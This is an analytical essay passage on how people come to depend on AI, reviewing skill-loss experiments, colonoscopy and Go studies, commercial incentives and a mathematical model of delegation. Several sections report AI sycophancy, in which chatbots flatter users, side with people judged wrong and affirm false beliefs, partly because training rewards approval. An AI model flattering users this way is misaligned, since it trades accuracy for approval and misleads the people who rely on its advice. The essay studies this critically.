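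The gap between programmers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and fixed them on their own, so they had the practice that Bainbridge's operator lacks when the machine fails. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer tools that write code without requiring the user to compose questions. Their experiment did not test this, but if they are right, the technology would contribute more to dependence as it improves, as Krook's argument implies.

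Other experiments have found less harm, or none. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Earlier AI use did no detectable harm, and less educated participants did slightly better if they had used it. The questions were about the same task, though, so participants could answer partly from what the AI had just told them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI advice and then without it. The advice helped while it lasted but had no reliable effect on performance afterwards. The players who had received it still rated their success in the unaided rounds more highly than the others did, which is one more reason to distrust people's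 estimates of how well they could manage without a system.

Almost all these tests took place within minutes of the AI's removal. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, but such trials are rare. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that the experiments do not establish durable skill loss. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model such a decline mathematically in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but they too call irreversible decline a hypothesis. The experiments give good reason to think that AI can displace practice and that people learn less when it does, but they do not show that anyone would struggle to catch up.

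The experiments also did not vary incentives, and the ones they used favoured taking the easy way out. Liu and colleagues paid the same for right and wrong answers. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat 150 dollars and told everyone to finish as fast as possible. Many workplaces have similar incentives, but a student with an exam next week or an apprentice whose master will question her has more reason to work a problem through. The experiments do not show whether the effect would persist when people have such reasons, so they cannot support the claim that dependence follows under almost any institutions.

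### Doctors with decades of practice

Studying experienced professionals can help show whether AI can also weaken skills that people already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those without AI in the three months after.

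The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. Before they had the system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

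Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come, or how long the doctors had spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

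The study's results with AI make these doubts more serious. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before AI was introduced. Randomised trials usually find that such systems raise detection. The shortfall was small enough to be chance, but adenomas may also have become rarer among the patients, or the doctors may have had less time. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI, because doctors who also worked with AI may have performed below their usual standard when it was off.

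Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would not have changed on their own in so short a time. But the same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the fall to doctors becoming less motivated and focused when AI is off, once they are used to having it. A lapse of attention can harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it should be much quicker to correct.

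A Norwegian trial looked at what happens after AI is permanently withdrawn. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Unlike the Polish study, which Mori also worked on, the trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

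Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors in their trial had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days and not others. However, the trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group was also still learning during the roughly two years the trial took them, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Still, this is one of the few studies to measure recovery, and it found no decline after the AI was removed. On this evidence, a hospital that switched off its polyp detector would probably return to its old detection rates, so it can rely on the system without being dependent on it.

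### Designs that make the user work

The claim that using a system displaces practice assumes that the system does the part of the work that users learn from. Some designs leave that part to the user. Bastani and colleagues tested one such design alongside unrestricted access to GPT-4 in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a randomised trial in high-school mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 students took part, and those with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everybody sat without it.

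Another group practised with a version of the chatbot set up as a tutor, which guided students through the problems instead of simply answering. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes this version as having largely removed the harm, while Liu and colleagues call the improvement partial. Both chatbot groups used the same underlying model, in the same schools and for the same exam, so the difference in their results must come from the chatbot's design. This counts against the view that harm to learning is built into any AI capable of doing the homework. The result is less encouraging about whether AI will make students better at mathematics, because the tutor made up most of the lost ground but did not put students ahead of those who had practised alone.

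Users can also make a plain chatbot behave more like a tutor by asking it different questions. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of their programmers and sorted 24 of those who had AI into six patterns of use:

| What they did with the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
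| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and they were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything to it. People who repeatedly had the AI fix errors scored worst and were also slow.

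Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their second experiment. Of the participants with AI, 61 per cent said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Another 27 per cent had asked for hints or clarifications and solved 76 per cent, almost the same share as people who never had AI. In the board game experiment, only players who had explained their thinking to the AI on at least 40 per cent of their turns did significantly better unaided than players without AI.

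But these people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 12 per cent who had AI available but said they had not used it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group without AI. Both groups had worked alone on the same problems, so the difference is more likely to reflect who they were than what they did. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The school trial is better evidence than these results because its students did not choose which version they got.

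A design also works only as long as people use it. A student whose tutor insists on hints can open an ordinary chatbot in another window, and the programmers who used AI against instructions suggest that many would. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found signs of this outside the laboratory. It examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. To isolate AI's effect, it compared problems that AI could solve easily with others, and unsupervised work with supervised work, where students had less opportunity to use AI. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes or limits on use can help more than marginally while AI that answers everything remains so tempting.

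### Go players kept their skill and improved it

Professional Go is a test of what happens when AI is far better than any human and everyone in the field uses it. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Within a few years professionals were routinely studying with programs stronger than themselves, though they are not allowed to consult one during a game.

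Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after AI overtook human players. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than new moves had been before.

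This is a before-and-after comparison, like the Polish study, but its baseline is decades of earlier games instead of three months. One weakness of its measure is that a program judged the moves, so a player could score better by memorising openings that programs rate highly, without necessarily understanding the game any better. To win, she still has to find good moves on her own once the game goes beyond what she memorised.

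Go shows that skill does not have to decline just because a superior AI is available and widely used. This is consistent with the claim that unpractised skills fade, because Go players never stop practising. The ban on AI during play guarantees every professional regular unaided practice, and prize money rewards those who are good at it. Few other occupations have anything like this. An accountant's employer, for example, wants a correct balance sheet and seldom cares whether she could have produced it alone. Institutions can therefore keep a skill alive alongside a much better machine, but they may have to be as demanding as those in professional Go.

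### The technology's part and the designer's part

Capable technology in any setting lets people get a result without exercising the skill that used to produce it, so doing the work by hand becomes a choice. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a student who had to hand in an original essay usually had to write it or find someone who would. Now she and her school have to decide whether she practises writing. Reliability adds to the effect, as Bainbridge saw, because people seldom have to take over from a system that rarely fails. Designers cannot remove this effect without making the system worse at its job.

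Whether the user then learns anything depends much more on design. Someone decides whether a chatbot gives the answer immediately or first asks for an attempt, whether it explains the code it writes, and whether a polyp detector runs all day or leaves some examinations to the doctor. Liu and colleagues set up the chatbot in their experiments to give complete answers on demand, and they note that one that taught by asking questions might have had a different effect. Most commercial assistants also answer immediately by default, and their makers have business reasons for this.

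When people want only the result of a task, a system that does it for them will displace practice however it is designed. A tutor can hold back an answer because the student is there to learn, but a firm would replace a payroll program that made the clerk calculate every tenth salary by hand. In work like payroll, the skill will survive only if someone pays for practice separately, as airlines do when they put pilots in simulators. The employer, the profession or the law decides whether workers get that practice.

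## How commercial incentives produce dependence

An employer may decide whether its workers keep practising a skill, but the company that sells the software has already decided how much of the work the software does for them. Those who put commerce first among the causes of dependence argue as follows:

1. A company's revenue grows when people use its product more and when fewer of them leave.
2. People use a product more when it pleases them in the moment, and they stay longer when leaving is costly.
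3. So a company that tries to raise its revenue will make its product more pleasing in the moment and more costly to leave.
4. Such a product becomes hard to do without, even if nobody at the company wants that.

A company can make its users dependent without planning to. Suppose it gives half its users a new version of a chatbot and keeps whichever version more people return to within a week. One version writes a user's awkward messages for her, and the other helps her write them herself. If more people return to the version that writes the messages, the company will keep it. After fifty such tests, its users may find it much harder to manage alone, even though the staff looked only at return rates. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users thought OpenAI had made the chatbot agreeable to keep them engaged,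 while others blamed the training process or the users themselves. This is evidence of what users believe, but choosing versions by return rate can produce dependence even if those users are wrong about OpenAI's intentions.

The argument is weakest at its last step, from keeping customers to making them dependent. People may keep paying for a product because it is useful or because they forgot to cancel, and neither amounts to dependence. A company also profits when customers depend on its own product, which is different from depending on chatbots in general. Someone who can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in an afternoon does not depend on either company, but she may still be unable to write a difficult letter without a chatbot.

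### Training on approval

After training a model on text, companies usually adjust it with human feedback. As Sharma and colleagues explain, they often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to favour answers that the preference model scores highly. Companies now also train on examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

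If people prefer answers that agree with them, this process can produce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that a model rewarded for affirming people learns to confuse sympathy for a user with endorsement of her beliefs. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its chatbot overly flattering. Those withdrawals are evidence that training can make a model too flattering, and that a company may correct the problem when it is obvious enough to cause a public backlash.

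Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model rewards answers that encourage people to hand over their judgement. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and had Claude write 32 responses to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best response from increasingly large sets. If the model had favoured the disempowering answers, their share among the chosen responses would have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. This counts against the simple claim that preference models reward such answers, at least for one company's model, but it also means that the model did little to discourage them.

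### What users approved of in 1.5 million conversations

The prompts in that test were artificial, but the main part of the study used real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user in one of the three ways described earlier, and called this possibility "disempowerment potential". An AI that confirms a delusion creates reality distortion potential, one that tells a user whether she is a good person creates value judgment distortion potential, and one that writes a script for ending her relationship creates action distortion potential.

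One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest. The researchers also rated signs of reliance and dependency, which they treated as something that makes disempowerment more likely and not as disempowerment in itself. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
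| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The last row comes closest to dependence in the sense used here. A case counted as severe if the user appeared unable to function without the AI, for example if she said she could not get through her day without it. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not check whether such statements were true.

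The rate varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

As mentioned earlier, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. This finding comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The pattern held for all three kinds of potential, but it reversed when the transcript showed that a user had acted on the AI's advice, or adopted its moral judgement, against her own values. Users who had adopted false beliefs, however, still rated their conversations highly. A company that relied on these ratings would therefore often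 learn of the harm too late, and might never learn of it when the harm was a false belief.

Anthropic emphasises that users asked for these answers, with questions such as "what should I do?", and that Claude complied. The transcripts support this, but the conclusion also suits the company because it places part of the responsibility on users. It is also compatible with the commercial explanation, because Anthropic decides how readily Claude complies.

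Anthropic employed the two lead authors and supplied the models that did the rating. The researchers found that more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. However, a company has little reason to invent findings this unflattering to its product.

The larger problem for the commercial argument is that the study covered one company's product and did not vary any incentive. It shows that a company could gain approval by letting users hand over their judgement, but not that Anthropic acted on that incentive. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. Anthropic also reports that its newer models are less sycophantic than its older ones, which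 is the opposite of what competition for approval alone would produce.

### Whether flattery brings people back

A company earns nothing from a thumbs-up unless the user returns. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether they would return. They first gave 11 AI models a large set of requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from a forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

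The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with the approving chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent better and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher.

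The paper's title refers to dependence, but the researchers measured trust and a stated intention to return, and people can intend to return to an adviser they could easily do without. The researchers also compared two extremes, telling one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). People may have liked the first chatbot mainly because the second condemned them. The researchers did not include a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

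*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more agreeable one and found a different result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to one of the chatbots before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. The gap was 59 points for the more agreeable chatbot. Participants found the more agreeable chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again when the choice had real consequences, though the evidence for this was weaker.

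The two studies are compatible if people like agreement, but only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared moderate and high levels of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already offer about as much validation as users want. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. If they are right, commercial pressure will tend to keep sycophancy near its present level. But personal quarrels may be different, because people probably care more about being told they are right about their marriage than about their investments.

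People who talked to the ordinary chatbot moved away from their initial leaning on average, and their answers improved on tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that AI would push people further towards the view they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the chatbot's answers outweighed the flattery. People may therefore return to a sycophantic chatbot largely because it is useful.

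The young adults surveyed in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* used chatbots for both validation and convenience. The 74 participants who described themselves as dependent typically rated the chatbot's support for their thoughts and feelings at 4 out of 5 as an influence on their use, compared with 3 for the others. They also agreed more strongly that they used chatbots to make their lives easier, typically giving this a 5, while the others gave it a 4. The survey cannot show whether validation made anyone dependent or whether people who already used chatbots heavily came to value it more.

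### Attachment and long conversations

A company can also keep users by giving them reasons to continue a conversation or feel close to the product. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chatbot format is itself a choice of this kind. A search engine returns a list of sources for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot gives a single confident answer and often suggests several things to do next, which makes it easier to continue than to stop and question the answer. Ghosh and colleagues base their argument on other people's research and did not test whether a different format would reduce dependence. The chatbot format may also have spread because people find it easy to use.

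Attachment can make an AI companion harder to leave, because the user loses more than a tool. The study of Claude conversations found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200, and these users most often treated the AI as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner. An agreeable companion might also make the alternatives less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that agrees with its user with a neutral one, and reports that the effect in its title develops over time. If the effect is large outside experiments, users would find it harder to leave the longer they stayed, even if the product never changed. Laws on addictive design mainly target features that prolong use in this way.

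### What defaults did in web search

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Google pays about 26 billion dollars a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, and it handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches. Google attributes this share to quality, while competition authorities blame its contracts. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 2,354 US desktop users to separate the possible reasons. Almost all participants used Google for most searches.

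When the researchers required one group to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent of its Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing, so very few had been staying with Google against their own preference. The researchers offered a second group money, usually 10 dollars, to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users offered 10 dollars, 58 per cent switched, and a third of those kept Bing when they could choose freely again. Most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

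The researchers offered a third group 10 dollars to make Bing their default for two days, and did not remind them to change it back. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of these, 38 per cent said they stayed because they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a statistical model of the market. They estimated that the effort of switching hardly mattered but that about a third of users persistently paid no attention to the choice. If everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both products were, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent. Google would keep about three quarters of the market on its merits. The default still helped Google considerably, mainly because people who never try Bing don't find out that they might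 like it.

The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. These participants noticed that the results were worse, but their use of Bing fell too little to distinguish from chance. A company whose users stay through habit or inattention may therefore be able to let its product get worse without losing many of them.

Participants were better educated and richer than average, and switching may be harder on phones. Several of the researchers had worked for Microsoft or consulted for Google. But the experiment's main limitation here is that it measured loyalty to a brand, and someone who moves from Google to Bing relies on web search as much as before. The finding about untried alternatives might still apply to dependence more broadly, because a student who has used a chatbot since she began writing essays has never learned how well she could write without one.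 An experiment could test this by paying people to work without AI for two weeks and then letting them choose whether to use it again.

### Bundles, stored memory and low prices

Bundling means selling several products together, as when a company adds an AI assistant to an office package that a customer already pays for. The customer then has little reason to pay for a rival assistant, and may be unable to drop the bundled one without giving up the whole package. Bundling works much like a default, except that an organisation's purchasing department may make the choice for thousands of people.

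Stored memory makes a chatbot harder to leave over time. A chatbot that has stored a year of a user's projects, preferences and medical worries can give her better answers than one without that information, and she would have to explain everything again if she switched. This happens even if the company added the memory only to improve its answers. A tool that exports the stored information in a usable form would remove much of that work, but a company has little financial reason to provide a good one. Like defaults, stored memory mainly ties the user to one company. It makes her dependent on AI in general only if she has kept no other record, as the Finnish accounting office had kept no separate record of what its program did.

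A company may also charge less than its product costs while it wins users, and raise the price later. This works only if customers cannot easily move to a rival. But low prices can create dependence on a whole class of products even if no single company can exploit it. If AI translation is almost free for three years, an agency may lay off its translators. If every supplier then raises its price, the agency can switch suppliers but can no longer do the work itself.

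### How the way of charging changes the incentive

These routes do not all work equally well for every business. A company may charge a fixed monthly subscription, show advertisements, or charge for each use:

| Route | Subscription | Advertising | Pay-per-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | Pleased users renew | Pleased users return and see more advertisements | Pleased users buy more, unless the buyer checks the results |
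| Attachment | Strong incentive, because attached users rarely cancel | Strong incentive | Strong incentive |
| Long sessions | Weak incentive, or a cost | Strong if advertisements earn more than answers cost | Strong incentive |
| Defaults and bundles | Bring in subscribers | Bring in viewers | Bring in buyers |
| Stored memory | Reduces cancellations | Keeps users and helps to target advertisements | Keeps buyers |
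| Low early prices | Cheap trials, then a higher fee | Few advertisements at first, then more | Free credit, then higher rates |

A common objection to the argument that commercial incentives produce dependence is that heavy users can cost a subscription company money. Suppose a subscriber pays 20 dollars a month and each answer costs the company 2 cents. If she asks 200 questions a month, the company keeps 16 dollars. If she asks 1,500, it loses 10. A company with the same costs that earned 3 cents per answer, from fees or advertisements, would make 2 dollars a month from the light user and 15 from the heavy one.

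The objection therefore shows that not every company profits from more use, but companies still have an incentive to stop people leaving. If 10 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months, and the light user in the example brings in 160 dollars after costs. If only 5 per cent cancel, she stays for twenty months and brings in 320 dollars. The most profitable subscriber asks few questions and never cancels, and might be someone who badly needs the product once a month or someone who has forgotten she is paying for it. Companies can also limit messages or sell heavy users a more expensive plan, which makes a subscription more like pay-per-use. In the Claude study, some of the most reliant users were distressed about message limits, so a limit that protects the company's margin does not necessarily free users from dependence.

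### Competition from more candid products

Another objection is that flattery is bad for business when customers can choose something better. A software firm that pays for a coding assistant will soon notice if it praises faulty code, and can switch to one that finds the faults. The participants who disliked extra sycophancy, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering updates, are evidence that market pressure can limit excessive flattery.

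Competition rewards better advice only when customers can tell good advice from bad. There may be no way to test advice about a personal quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A more candid rival could lose users the first time it told them they were wrong. Competition is therefore likely to work better for code than for advice about a marriage. The Claude study found the highest rates of disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships.

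Competition can also reduce sycophancy without reducing dependence. If a company wins customers with more accurate and candid answers, they have better reasons to consult it and may practise their own judgement less. Krook's worry about AI that makes better decisions than people applies fully to an honest product. The commercial argument is strongest when what pleases people does not serve them well. When a product does both, incentives still speed up its spread, but its usefulness does more to explain why people stop managing without it.

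### Free and open models

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it without paying its maker for each answer. A student who has such a model write her essays misses the same practice as a student with a subscription. People can therefore come to rely on AI even when no company has a commercial reason to keep them as customers, which supports the case for ranking technology first among the causes of dependence.

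Open models are also subject to commercial influence. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy across all 11 models they tested, seven of which were open-weight models from companies such as Meta and Mistral. Like the makers of closed models, these companies want people to adopt their models, and they use similar training methods. A model can therefore flatter its users even when its maker earns nothing from an individual conversation, but we can't tell from these results what developers would build if they had no reason to compete for users.

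A user of an open model can keep a copy that nobody can withdraw, alter or make more expensive, although she still has to pay for a computer that can run it. This removes most of the ways a company can make it hard to leave, so it greatly reduces her dependence on a supplier. However, if she has stopped writing without AI, having an open model does not make it easier for her to start again.

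## How habits and social pressure produce dependence

The student with an open model may come to depend on it one essay at a time. If the model writes better than she does this term, she will use it for more of her essays. By next term she will have had less practice, so the gap between her writing and the model's will be wider and she will have more reason to use it. Each choice is sensible for the essay in front of her. Her classmates may add to the pressure, because once they all hand in polished work, her unaided essays will look worse by comparison.

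On this account, people can become dependent through their own ordinary choices, without a firm or regulator pushing them. The system must still be good enough to be worth using, so this account competes more with the commercial explanation than with the technological one.

### Skill and delegation affect each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe the student's situation mathematically. A person faces a long series of similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest to an AI. Her skill rises when she does the work and gets feedback on it, and decays when she delegates. She delegates more as long as the AI's work is better than hers, and less when hers is better. In symbols:

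dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The left-hand sides are the rates at which skill and delegation change over time. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The person's skill, from 0 (the level it drifts to without practice) to 1 (the best possible) | Changes |
| p | The share of tasks she delegates, from 0 to 1 | Changes |
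| θₐ | The AI's skill, on the same scale as hers | 0.5 |
| Δ | How strongly skill decays under delegation | 2 |
| κ | How quickly she adjusts her delegation | 3 |

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the gain from practice, which is larger when she does more of the work herself and has more left to learn. The loss, Δpθ, is larger when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures how far her work falls short of perfect, and (1 − θₐ)² measures the same for the AI. Delegation rises when her shortfall is larger than the AI's. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

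If a teacher fixes delegation at 0.3, only skill, θ, can change. Beginners and experts both end up at θ = 0.54, where the gain in skill, 0.7(1 − θ), equals the loss, 2 × 0.3 × θ.

If people choose how much to delegate to an AI, the outcome depends on where they start. In a hypothetical case, two people with a skill of 0.5 both use an AI with a skill of 0.5. One starts by delegating 30 per cent of her tasks and the other 36 per cent. At first neither has a reason to change, because the AI is as good as they are. But the first person practises just enough for her skill to rise above the AI's, so she delegates less, practises more and eventually does everything herself with a skill of 1. The second person practises slightly too little to maintain her skill. It falls below the AI's, so she delegates more and eventually delegates everything, with a skill of 0.

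Both ends are stable, meaning that someone close to either one returns to it after a small disturbance. A tipping point lies between them at a skill of 0.5 and delegation of 0.33, where the person and the AI are equally good and practice exactly offsets decay. People with less skill tip at a lower level of delegation, so beginners are most at risk. This is an example of path dependence, in which small early differences can have lasting effects on the outcome.

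A better AI moves the tipping point. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the tipping point is at a skill of 0.8 and delegation of only 0.11, so even someone as skilled as the AI would end up delegating everything if she started by delegating more than about one task in nine. The person who started by delegating 30 per cent, and who outgrew the weaker AI, now ends up delegating everything too. This AI is better than she is from the start, so her delegation rises immediately, and once it passes about a third, her skill starts to fall.

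Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, someone who starts out less skilled than the AI does better with it at first but eventually does worse than if she had never used it. The early advantage can last much longer when the AI is very good, so a manager who looked only at her finished work might see nothing wrong for years.

### How a default can decide the outcome

Huang and Vishnoi treat the starting level of delegation as reflecting what someone already believes about AI, but an employer's rules or a product's settings could also determine it. Suppose a firm tells recruits to use AI for half of their reports for the first few months and then lets them choose. For a recruit with a skill of 0.5, using an AI with the same skill, that level of delegation is well above the threshold of 0.33. By the time she can choose, her skill has fallen below the AI's, so she delegates even more. If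 the firm had required AI for only a fifth of the reports, her skill would have risen above the AI's and she would have chosen to delegate less. A word processor that offers a full draft before the user has typed anything could have the same effect as requiring AI for half of the reports.

If the firm never lifted its rule and delegation stayed fixed at half, the recruit's skill would settle at 0.33 instead of 0, because she would still have to write the other half of the reports herself. In the model, a permanent quota therefore protects the skill of people past the tipping point better than free choice does.

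The same recruit with the same software can end up at either extreme, which supports the view that organisational choices matter a great deal. But these choices have less effect as the AI improves. With an AI skill of 0.8, if a firm asked for only a fifth of the reports and then let the recruit choose, she would still end up delegating everything. The firm would have to do more, such as making delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi model this as a penalty added to the AI's shortfall, which could represent extra checking or the value a person places on staying in practice. With a penalty of 0.21, an AI with a skill of 0.8 is only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, and the tipping point moves back to where it was.

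### How far to trust the model

Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a description of the kinds of behaviour that can occur. They did not calibrate it to data from people, and they invented the paper's only data set to show how someone might fit the model to real data. The threshold of 0.33 therefore does not mean that people can safely delegate a third of their work. The equations do not specify whether the decline takes weeks or decades.

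Huang and Vishnoi still found the two stable ends when they changed their equations to let the AI be better at some tasks than others, give people several skills, or let people learn by studying the AI's work. Learning from the AI raises the lower end without removing it. If this learning is as strong as the decay in skill, for example, someone who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill. But all these variants keep the assumption that people delegate more when the AI does better. Under other assumptions, a model by Jolakoski and colleagues that tracks accumulated knowledge and the ability to reason in new situations can produce a repeating cycle of rise and fall.

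A more questionable assumption is that anyone who practises without AI eventually reaches the best possible performance, and so overtakes any AI that is less than perfect. Real people stop improving at some point, and someone whose best work is still worse than the AI's will delegate more and more, wherever she starts, unless something else stops her. Professional Go players are worse than AI at the game, but they keep practising because the rules forbid using AI during games. For very capable systems, then, the argument from habit becomes much the same as Krook's argument that people have little reason to decide for themselves once AI decides better.

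A good test would randomly assign some people to get AI from their first day in a job and others to get it only after several months. Researchers would then regularly have everyone do some tasks without AI. These tasks would have to be chosen at random, not by the workers, because people probably delegate what they are worst at. If early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started equally skilled, that would be strong evidence against the model. The experiments on skill loss described earlier were mostly too short to settle this.

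### Habit and self-control

The people in this model always do what seems best to them at the time. But many people say they use their phones more than they want to, and economists distinguish two reasons. Habit formation means using something today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. This can happen when people delegate a task and lose the skill to do it themselves. A self-control problem means people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation without a self-control problem can be harmless or even welcome, as when someone practises the piano every day and comes to enjoy it.

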